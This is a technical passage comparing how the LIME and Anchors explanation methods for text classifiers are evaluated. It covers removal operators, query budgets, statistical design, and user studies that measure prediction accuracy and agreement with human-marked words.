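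Anchors can also use the language model BERT to fill the gaps, which should give more natural sentences. In their paper on FRED, Lopardo and colleagues report that this option is ten times slower, even on small documents, that it doesn't significantly improve the explanations, and that the sentences often still make no sense. FRED instead uses words of the opposite sentiment, because replacing "great" with "amazing" would hardly change the prediction, and FRED would miss the influence of "great".

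The operator can change which words are sufficient. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it has more positive than negative words, and the review is "Good soup, good bread, friendly staff". Each word outside the kept set changes with probability 1/2. Suppose also that, because the surrounding words are positive, the language model replaces an adjective with a positive word 80% of the time, a neutral one 10% and a negative one 10%. The table gives the precision of three sets.

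| Words kept | Delete all occurrences | Mask single positions | Language model | Opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| "good", "friendly" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the same classifier and a threshold of 0.95, the shortest sufficient subset has one word under deletion or masking, none under language-model replacement, and two under opposite-sentiment replacement.

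Metrics also depend on the removal operator. If an explanation consists of all three adjectives, masking them always changes the label. When the language model replaces them, the label changes only 8% of the time, because the model mostly inserts words of praise again. An evaluator who used language-model replacement would conclude that the adjectives hardly matter.

Lopardo and colleagues scored both the masking and opposite-sentiment versions of FRED by masking, which partly tests whether an explainer benefits from sharing the metric's operator. With RoBERTa on restaurant reviews, both versions selected 12.7% of the text and had almost equal sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, but the masking version had the better deletion curve, with an area of 0.146 against 0.198. With a random forest on tweets, both selected 10.8% of the text and the opposite-sentiment version had the higher comprehensiveness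 score, 0.386 against 0.295, so sharing the operator does not guarantee a better score. Perhaps replacing an insult with a kind word changes the forest's output more than masking it does, which makes the important word easier to distinguish from sampling noise.

### Texts unlike the training data

A classifier trained only on complete reviews has never had to label "good UNK UNK UNK friendly UNK". Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the model's output on them depends partly on its prior and its random starting weights. An explanation based on these outputs therefore also reflects the prior and starting weights, though people take it to describe what the model learned from its data.

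Suppose two models are trained identically except for the random seed, and both assign the same label to a review with a confidence of 0.95. When all but the selected words are masked, the first model's confidence falls to 0.90 and the second's to 0.40. The sufficiency score of those words is then 0.05 for the first model and 0.55 for the second.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training text with random tokens removed and the label unchanged. One objection is that the label may no longer fit once the evidence for it is removed. In the supplement to their paper, they argue that a good model will learn to lower its confidence when it can detect that part of the text is missing. The method lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

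Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy, and the explanation then describes the retrained model rather than the original. Training also doesn't fully match testing, because it removes tokens at random while an explainer selects them deliberately. Training on an explainer's own selections would have needed up to 1,000 times as many forward passes (runs of the model on one input).

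In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) count an attribution as faithful only if the model has trained on the kind of altered input used to define it. They argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks often fail this condition. Earlier work added masking during fine-tuning, and they extend it to pretraining. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens in texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. They say this makes the model familiar with removed tokens by design.

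That is a developer's claim about its own model. If it is true, it removes one objection to masking-based tests, but it doesn't settle which test to use. LIME's top words and an anchor would still support different claims about Steerling-8B.

### Search methods against LIME and Anchors

Hase and colleagues compared five removal operators and found that some produce stranger inputs than others. They tested every explainer with one operator, an attention mask, which stops the model from attending to a token. Unlike deletion, the mask doesn't shift the positions of the remaining tokens. Both metrics also used the mask, so no explainer had the advantage of being the only one to match the metrics' operator.

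They also introduced four methods that search directly for the set of tokens with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness score. The most successful, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets of the required size, repeatedly exchanges tokens, and keeps a change only if the score improves. On six text datasets, it was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its lead over the second-best method reached 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness, where a point is 0.01 of probability.

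Hase and colleagues scored every method at four sparsity levels, each of which sets the maximum number of tokens in an explanation. The search methods always used the maximum, but Anchors could return fewer tokens, so a one-token anchor could be compared with a five-token set. The researchers also limited Anchors to 1,000 forward passes and, because it ran slowly, tested it on between three and ten trained models per dataset instead of always ten.

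The next table gives results for the 500 shortest test sentences of SST-2, a film-review dataset. These sentences are short enough to check every possible set, and the last row shows the results of doing so. "Standard" models were trained on complete texts only, and "CT" models were trained with Counterfactual Training.

| | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, CT | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, CT |
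|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |
| Parallel Local Search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.28 | 49.25 |
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

Anchors scores more than 20 points below LIME on comprehensiveness with both kinds of model. Part of the gap is probably due to subset size, since an anchor could contain fewer tokens than the limit allowed, and part to the metric, which gives a sufficient subset a lower score whenever other words also support the label.

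The sufficiency columns are more surprising. LIME and Anchors nearly tie on the standard models, where LIME leads by 1.5 points and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On the CT models, LIME leads by 11.8 points and the intervals are far apart. The sentences and explainers are the same, so only the models' training differs. The gap is possibly larger on the CT models because a standard model can stay confident on a few tokens for reasons unrelated to those tokens, which makes almost any set look sufficient. A model trained on partial texts may lower its confidence instead, so very short anchors do badly.

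Hase and colleagues tuned their new search methods on validation data, trying several values for each setting, such as 1, 5, 10 or 25 parallel searches. They ran LIME with the package's defaults, and Anchors with its defaults apart from the changes described above. This difference in tuning might explain part of the search methods' lead, but it can't explain the large gap between Anchors and LIME.

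### The settings used for the text detectors

In experiments on detectors of machine-written text, Schoenegger and colleagues found that Anchors' search with default settings often failed to finish a single document within an hour. They changed several settings to make the search feasible and shortened LIME's sampling to match SHAP's runtime.

| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | Tokens masked | Up to 20% of tokens rewritten by a language model |
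| Sampling limit | 1,000 copies, or 500 for DetectGPT | 200 copies per candidate anchor |
| Precision threshold | – | 0.75 |
| Time per document, RoBERTa detectors | about 30 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| Time per document, DetectGPT | about 415 seconds | about 15 minutes |

SHAP ran with its default parameters and, like LIME, with masks.

Both changes to Anchors make an anchor a weaker guarantee of the label. A threshold of 0.75 lets the label change in up to one copy in four, instead of one in twenty at the default of 0.95. In the soup-and-bread review, masking single positions gives the empty set a precision of 0.88, so the anchor would have one word at the default threshold and none at 0.75. The 20% limit also makes the label easier to keep, because at least 80 words of a 100-word answer survive in every copy, compared with about 50 under the default masking. Both changes therefore favor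 short anchors, which leave little to remove in a removal test.

The operators also differ between search and test. Schoenegger and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text when searching for anchors, because this made the search considerably faster, but they masked the anchors' tokens in the removal test. LIME and SHAP used masking for both. When a language model rewrites part of a human answer, it inserts machine-written words, which these detectors are meant to detect. The label "human" may therefore be harder to hold than the label "machine", for a reason unrelated to the original words.

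LIME also lost accuracy because it used 500 copies instead of its default 5,000. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so this made the error about three times as large. For texts of 50 to 150 words, 500 copies provide only a handful per coefficient. SHAP's Partition explainer builds its tree of tokens deterministically and gives identical results on every run with the two RoBERTa detectors. Part of SHAP's lead in stability over repeated runs therefore comes from the limits on LIME's sampling, and running LIME with 5,000 copies would show how much.

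### What an equal budget would mean

Giving each explainer the same number of queries is the obvious way to equalise effort, but it can leave Anchors with imprecise estimates. A 100-word text has 100 one-word candidates, so 1,000 queries allow only ten copies for each before the search considers any pairs. If a candidate's true precision is 0.75, an estimate from ten copies has a standard error of 0.14. Even the bandit method has to use some queries on every candidate. DetectGPT takes 0.9 seconds per text, so Anchors could make at most about 1,000 queries even in the 15 minutes it ran on it.

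Methods that make the same number of queries can also take very different amounts of time. When Hase and colleagues ran methods on 500 long documents, limiting each to about 1,000 passes, LIME took 2.5 hours, Parallel Local Search took 5 and Anchors took 17. Much depends on the software, since a graphics card processes texts faster in batches than one by one. Comparing methods at equal time therefore favors those with more efficient code, which is fair to a user who has to wait for the answer but less fair as a judgment of the algorithm.

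The comparison also depends on how many explanations the budget has to cover. A single LIME run ranks all the tokens and so provides a set of any size, while a subset search has to start again for each size. Hase and colleagues tested the search both with a separate budget for each size and with one budget shared across sizes. The table shows results for CT models on Evidence Inference, a dataset of reports on medical trials. In the middle column, the search divides 1,000 passes among the four sparsity levels.

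| Evidence Inference | LIME, 1,000 passes in all | Search, 1,000 passes in all | Search, 1,000 passes per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency score | −14.9 | −13.8 | −20.3 |
| Comprehensiveness score | 34.0 | 25.3 | 38.7 |

LIME scores better when the budget covers all four explanation sizes, and Parallel Local Search scores better when it covers only one. Counting one search is appropriate for showing readers a single list of five words, while counting all four is appropriate for a slider that lengthens the explanation.

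A more informative design reports quality at several query budgets, say 250, 1,000 and 4,000, along with the time each took. If the explainers rank in the same order at every budget, the budget doesn't matter much. If Anchors passes LIME only at 4,000, readers can decide whether they can run that many queries. It also helps to test each method at its default settings, because most people will use them.

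### Which documents the comparison uses

The same experiments suggest that which explainer scores best can depend on text length. The next table gives comprehensiveness for CT models, again with 1,000 passes for all four levels together.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | LIME | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| SNLI | 24 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 36.3 | 32.0 |
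| FEVER | 279 | 22.1 | 15.2 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 28.6 | 17.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | 34.0 | 25.3 |

The search does better than LIME on the two datasets with short texts and worse on the other four, although the confidence intervals overlap on SST-2 and BoolQ. With 250 passes, the search can try all 165 sets of three words in an 11-word sentence, but a 482-word report has 18.5 million such sets. The datasets also differ in their tasks, so cutting the same documents to several lengths would be a cleaner test. Still, the choice of documents would have changed a paper's conclusion, from favoring the search if it used only film-review sentences to favoring LIME if it used only long documents.

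Confidence matters at least as much for Anchors. Lopardo and colleagues show that an anchor's precision for a linear classifier depends on how far the total score stays above the boundary after random masking, relative to the spread that masking causes. Suppose each of a review's 36 words adds or subtracts 0.25 from a logistic model's total. With 24 positive and 12 negative words, the total is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. Masking every word with probability 1/2 leaves the label unchanged 97% of the time, so the anchor is empty. With 21 positive and 15 negative words, the total is 1.5 and the confidence is 0.82. The label then stays the same only 80% of the time, and the anchor needs five positive words to reach a precision of 0.95.

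A modest difference in confidence is thus enough to change an anchor from empty to five words long. Well-trained classifiers are confident on most texts, so a random sample of documents contains mostly cases where theory predicts very short anchors. Sampling only uncertain predictions would make Anchors look better than it does in ordinary use. An evaluator can instead draw equal numbers of documents from several confidence bands, report results for each band, and weight the bands by their real frequency for the overall figure.

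The FRED experiments explained only positive predictions, which hides another difference. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good" and negative otherwise. Masking can never add "good" to a negative review, so every negative review has an empty anchor. If a language model fills the gaps instead, it might write "good", and the anchor then needs words that prevent this. LIME gives every word in a negative review a score of zero.

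### Paired differences, repeated seeds and failed runs

Scores vary much more between documents than between explainers. On the restaurant reviews, their standard deviation is about 0.5. With 100 such reviews per explainer, the difference between two explainers' averages would have a standard error of about 0.07 if the averages were treated as independent. Most of the gaps in published tables would then be too small to distinguish from noise.

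Since both explainers receive the same documents, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other within each document and average the differences. Suppose LIME and Anchors select the same word in 90 of 100 reviews. In the other ten, removing one explainer's word eliminates all the confidence and removing the other's eliminates none. The result favors LIME in seven of these reviews and Anchors in three. LIME's average score is then 0.04 higher, and the standard error of the paired difference is 0.03, less than half the unpaired figure. This lead could still be due to chance, because ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. If the same proportions held in a larger sample, about 240 reviews would be enough to establish LIME's lead.

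LIME and Anchors both sample at random, so a single run may produce an unusually good or bad explanation. Running each five times and averaging the results for each document reduces that noise. Treating the five runs as separate observations is a mistake, because 100 reviews would then count as 500 and the standard error could shrink to less than half its proper size. Similarly, the 915 predictions in Schoenegger and colleagues' removal test come from 305 documents, each classified by three detectors, so a confidence interval should treat each document as one observation.

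Results also vary with the classifier's random seed, so Hase and colleagues trained ten models per dataset. Where Anchors was run on only some of these models, its average and LIME's cover different models, and the two should be compared only on the models both were run on.

Anchors stops as soon as a candidate passes, so its runtime varies widely. In Lopardo and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, Anchors averaged 56 seconds with a standard deviation of 115, while LIME averaged 67 seconds with a standard deviation of 9. A few documents must therefore have taken Anchors several minutes. A two-minute limit would cut off those runs but almost none of LIME's, and failed runs are easily left out of the results.

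Anchors tends to run out of time on documents where small sets of tokens fail to hold the label, so leaving these documents out removes the cases where it has the most trouble. If the software returns its best candidate when the time budget runs out, that set looks like any other anchor even though it never reached the threshold. The evaluator should record how many documents each explainer attempted, how many it finished and how many anchors fell short of the threshold. Unfinished documents should be scored by what the user would have received at the deadline, even if that is nothing.

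## Tests with people and with human-marked words

People can read a list of weighted words or an anchor as the software displays it, so a test with people can compare the two without converting either. The usual design is forward simulation, which tests whether people predict a model's outputs better after seeing explanations. Participants study some predictions with their explanations, then guess the model's output on new inputs. They check whether an anchor's words appear in the new text or, with LIME, add up the weights of the words that appear. The evaluator then counts how many guesses match the model's outputs.

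The drawback is that the result reflects everything the participants saw. LIME and Anchors pick different words, tend to show different numbers of words, and display them differently, as bars, colored text or a rule. If one group predicts better, any of these differences may be the cause. Predicting outputs is also just a stand-in for what users do with explanations. *CoAX* (2026), which models how people interpret attribution scores, notes a gap between simulating an AI's outputs and making better real decisions, such as when to rely on the AI.

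### Answering only when confident

*Nothing Else Matters* proposed measuring how often people think they can predict the model, how often they are then right, and how much effort it takes. But its experiments used only simulated users, whose results depend on how the researchers assume people apply LIME, as the 2018 Anchors paper shows. For boosted trees on income data, a simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every input was right 81% of the time, compared with 96% for anchors where they applied. A more cautious user, who answered only when LIME's linear model was confident enough to match the anchors' precision, could apply a LIME explanation to 20% of the income data and an anchor to 10%. On loan data, this user could apply a LIME explanation to 9% and an anchor to 28%.

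The paper then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two of the tasks used tabular data, on income and on re-arrest after prison. The other two used a system that answers questions about a picture, and the explanations selected words from the question. None of the tasks was text classification.

On the tabular tasks, students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second, and predicted ten new cases after each step. They used LIME for one dataset and Anchors for the other. For each picture, they predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. They were told to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". LIME's explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five.

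| | Answers that were right: LIME | Anchors | Cases answered: LIME | Anchors | Seconds per case: LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
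| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

After seeing one anchor, students were right at least 93% of the time when they answered, but they answered fewer than half of the cases. With LIME, they answered more cases on every task but were clearly less accurate on most tasks.

Ignoring the unanswered cases favors Anchors, because people can see when an anchor applies, which encourages them to decline the other cases. If each "I don't know" on the tabular tasks instead counted as a coin toss between the two labels, LIME's users would be right on about 66% of all cases in the income data after one explanation (0.892 × 0.683 + 0.108 × 0.5).

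| Right on all cases, with coin tosses | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two | 81% | 73% |
| Re-arrest, one | 77% | 62% |
| Re-arrest, two | 64% | 71% |

If declined cases are scored as coin flips, each explainer does better in two comparisons. Students forced to guess would probably be right more than half the time, which would help Anchors more because its users declined more cases. The samples are also small. The shares of cases answered are consistent with 13 students judging ten cases each, so the 97.8% figure for a single anchor on the re-arrest data comes from only about 32 answers.

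Students were faster with anchors on every task. Part of the time saved may come from the unanswered cases, since students can presumably see quickly that an anchor doesn't apply. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

### Forced answers on reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test that included text. They required an answer on every input, so that explanations that rarely apply had no advantage. They also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, because otherwise participants could do well by guessing the true label. In the forward test, they used different inputs for the explanations and the test, because LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, which would give away the answer.

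The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses across 39 tests, which covered LIME, Anchors and three other methods. The text model classified sentences from film reviews, and the tabular model classified incomes. In the forward test, participants studied 16 predictions and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and repeated the test. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

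The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | 1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) |
| Tabular data | 11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) | 5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) |
| Forward test | 5.7 (−3.4 to 14.8) | 0.9 (−9.6 to 11.3) |
| Counterfactual test | 5.3 (−5.3 to 15.8) | 5.7 (−2.3 to 13.6) |

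Only LIME on tabular data has an interval that excludes zero (p = 0.014). This doesn't establish that LIME beats Anchors there, because the interval for the 6.2-point difference between them runs from about −6 to 19 if we treat the two estimates as independent. On text, neither explainer had a detectable effect, and the true difference could be more than 12 points in either direction.

One counterfactual item shows why an anchor can be of little help in this test. The model labelled a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". When an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, the model's label became negative. The anchor no longer applied to the edited text, so how well Anchors does in such a test depends partly on how often the edits change the anchor's words. LIME's five words included all three that changed, but their weights were all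 below 0.04, so a reader would not have expected a new label. Only 7 of 13 participants answered correctly after seeing explanations from the various methods.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On text, LIME averaged 4.78 and Anchors 3.86, whereas respondents to the 2018 poll had preferred Anchors. The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

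### The best-rated explainer and the largest fall in accuracy

Schoenegger and colleagues adapted this design for their detectors of machine-written text. People have less idea which features might matter for this task than for judging film reviews. The 36 participants all had a background in computer science, and each saw explanations from one explainer for one detector. Each participant predicted that detector's output on 18 documents, before and after studying explanations of other documents.

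| | Right before | Right after | Relative change | p | Rating for "will help me predict" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −13.12% | 0.006 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.67% | 1.000 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +3.07% | 0.551 | 2.84 |

The changes are relative to the starting accuracy, so LIME's −13.12% is a fall of 9.7 percentage points. With 12 participants per explainer, that is 139 right answers out of 216 instead of 160, or on average fewer than two lost per person. The gains are one right answer for Anchors and five for SHAP.

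LIME's users became less accurate on all three detectors, but no single drop is significant on its own (p = 0.057, 0.134 and 0.359). The overall p-value of 0.006 is probably too low, because the test treats the 216 answers as independent although each participant gave 18. LIME's users still gave the highest ratings on all three questions, including whether the explanation would help them predict the detector. SHAP, which did best in most of the automated tests, came second.

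The choice of documents may have put Anchors at a disadvantage. Schoenegger and colleagues paired each test document with a similar document whose explanation participants would study. They chose six of the 18 pairs using LIME, six using SHAP and six using Anchors. In the pairs chosen using LIME or SHAP, the two documents had similar attribution scores, but the studied document's anchor might not appear in the test document, in which case it would not help participants predict the test document's label.

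Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that length explains part of LIME's poor result, because LIME showed ten weighted words while SHAP scored every word. Their experiment can't settle this, because the two explainers also differed in how they chose words and in their default displays. The experiment also had a between-subjects design, so each participant used only one explainer, and the groups' accuracy already ranged from 69% to 76% before they saw any explanations.

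Having each participant use both explainers would control for differences between people, but LIME would still always have the shorter list. To isolate the effect of length, the evaluator would need to show both LIME and SHAP with ten words and with all words. If SHAP's top ten words also lowered accuracy, length would be the likely cause. The results for Anchors count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since anchors also had at most ten tokens and their users did not become less accurate.

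### Separating content from display

The same approach works for display if each explainer's output is shown in more than one form. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) did this for one of its two methods, which removes one feature at a time and whose scores it showed both as charts and as text. It showed SHAP's scores only as charts. It found no evidence that the types of explanation differed in how well people objectively understood them. It concluded that format, rather than content, may improve the user's experience in some contexts.

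More recent experiments have had different results on how much format matters. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), people read medical articles with words highlighted according to a model's attention weights. On systematic reviews, they rated the highlighting's helpfulness 2.58 on average when background color showed the weights and 1.75 when bars did, although people generally read values more accurately from bar lengths than from color. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) randomly assigned people to visual, rule-based or verbal explanations of an optimization task and found that explanations mattered but their format did not. That experiment measured performance as well as opinions, which may explain the different results.

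*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) crossed three types of explanation with four forms of presentation in a study of 24 people, using image models. One form had a slider that hid the less important parts. On text, such a slider would let an evaluator change the length of LIME's list without changing the explainer. Similarly, users can already click on the words in Anchors' default display to see shorter rules and how often each one holds.

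In a much larger study, *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on tabular data. They showed weights in a table and rules as a decision tree, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation type from the effect of the display. Weights helped people more in predicting a roughly linear model of wine quality, and rules helped more with a less linear model of mushroom edibility. Participants found rules harder to apply from memory than with the tree in front of them. The explanations described each model as a whole, so the results don't transfer directly to LIME and Anchors, which explain single predictions. But they fit the earlier finding that a ranking needs extra tokens when words matter only in combination.

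None of these experiments compares LIME with Anchors on text in more than one display. An evaluator could highlight the anchor's words and an equal number of LIME's top words in the same color. This would remove the difference in appearance, but it would also remove LIME's weights and the claim that the anchor's words are enough to keep the label. A shared display is therefore another conversion, and it makes sense to test the default displays as well.

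A forward-simulation test can also go wrong because the explanation misdescribes the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) controls for this by simulating the AI, so the researchers know which points of a time series each classification depends on. Participants complete 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, and all see the explanation as a heatmap. A similar test on text could use one of the hand-written rules, for which both the correct scores and the sufficient subsets are known.

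### Agreement with words that people marked

Researchers can involve people with less effort by having them mark the words that justify a label once, then comparing every explainer's output with those words. The result depends heavily on the explanation's length. Suppose a person marks "great", "fresh" and "warm" as the reasons the review "Terrible parking and slow waiters, but the soup was great, fresh and warm" is positive.

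| Explanation | Share of its words that are marked | Share of marked words it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: "great" | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| LIME's positive words: "great", "fresh", "warm", "the" | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| LIME's top word: "great" | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The anchor does better than LIME's four words on the first measure and worse on the second. If the evaluator keeps only LIME's top word, the two explainers tie on both. In information retrieval, the first measure is called precision and the second is called recall. This precision is different from an anchor's precision.

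El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, scored LIME, SHAP and Anchors against human-marked words on eight sentiment models. Ten data scientists marked words in 1,973 sentences from film reviews. The sentences averaged 20.9 words, of which at least one person marked 3.1 and everyone who labelled the sentence marked 0.9. In 934 sentences, no word was marked by everyone, so when El Zini and colleagues counted only unanimous words, no explanation of those sentences could include a correct word.

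They report that Anchors consistently agreed best with the marked words. Besides the two measures in the table, they calculated the share of unmarked words that an explanation selects, where lower is better. With about three marked words per sentence, at most about 31% of the words in a ten-word explanation can be marked, and the explanation selects at least 39% of the unmarked words. If a one-word anchor picks a marked word, 100% of its words are marked and it selects 0% of the unmarked words, but it finds at most about a third of the marked words. Length could therefore explain a lead for Anchors on two of the measures, but not on the share of marked words found.

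El Zini and colleagues also weighted each word by its score, which increased Anchors' lead. This may be partly because the two methods' weights are on different scales. In the soup review, LIME found all three marked words, with scores of 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05. Dividing their sum by three gives a weighted recall of only 0.14. Anchors' explanations have a confidence close to 1, and if that confidence is used as the weight of "great", the anchor's weighted recall is 0.33.

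El Zini and colleagues gave models only the words in each explanation. Anchors, which had agreed best with people, came last on six of the eight models. BERT was 93% accurate on LIME's words, 88% on SHAP's and 67% on Anchors'. Like the sufficiency score, this test puts Anchors at a disadvantage, but it shows that the two kinds of evaluation can rank the same explainers in opposite orders.

Agreement with human-marked words is not evidence about the model, because the people who marked them were explaining the sentiment of the sentence and had no information about how any model worked. Suppose a classifier labels every review that mentions "soup" as positive, and people marked "great", "fresh" and "warm" in one of those reviews. An explainer that returns "soup" is correct but matches none of the marked words. A program that picks words of praise from a dictionary matches all three without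 querying the classifier.

Low agreement with human-marked words can mean that the explainer picked the wrong words or that the model relies on words a person wouldn't choose. El Zini and colleagues found higher agreement for transformers such as BERT than for older networks and concluded that transformers are more explainable, but transformers may rely on words more like the ones people mark. Agreement does measure how plausible an explanation looks to a reader, and a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction can make the reader trust that prediction more. In the newsgroup example, LIME attributed a prediction about atheism to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Nobody would have marked those words as reasons, but they revealed the classifier's flaw.
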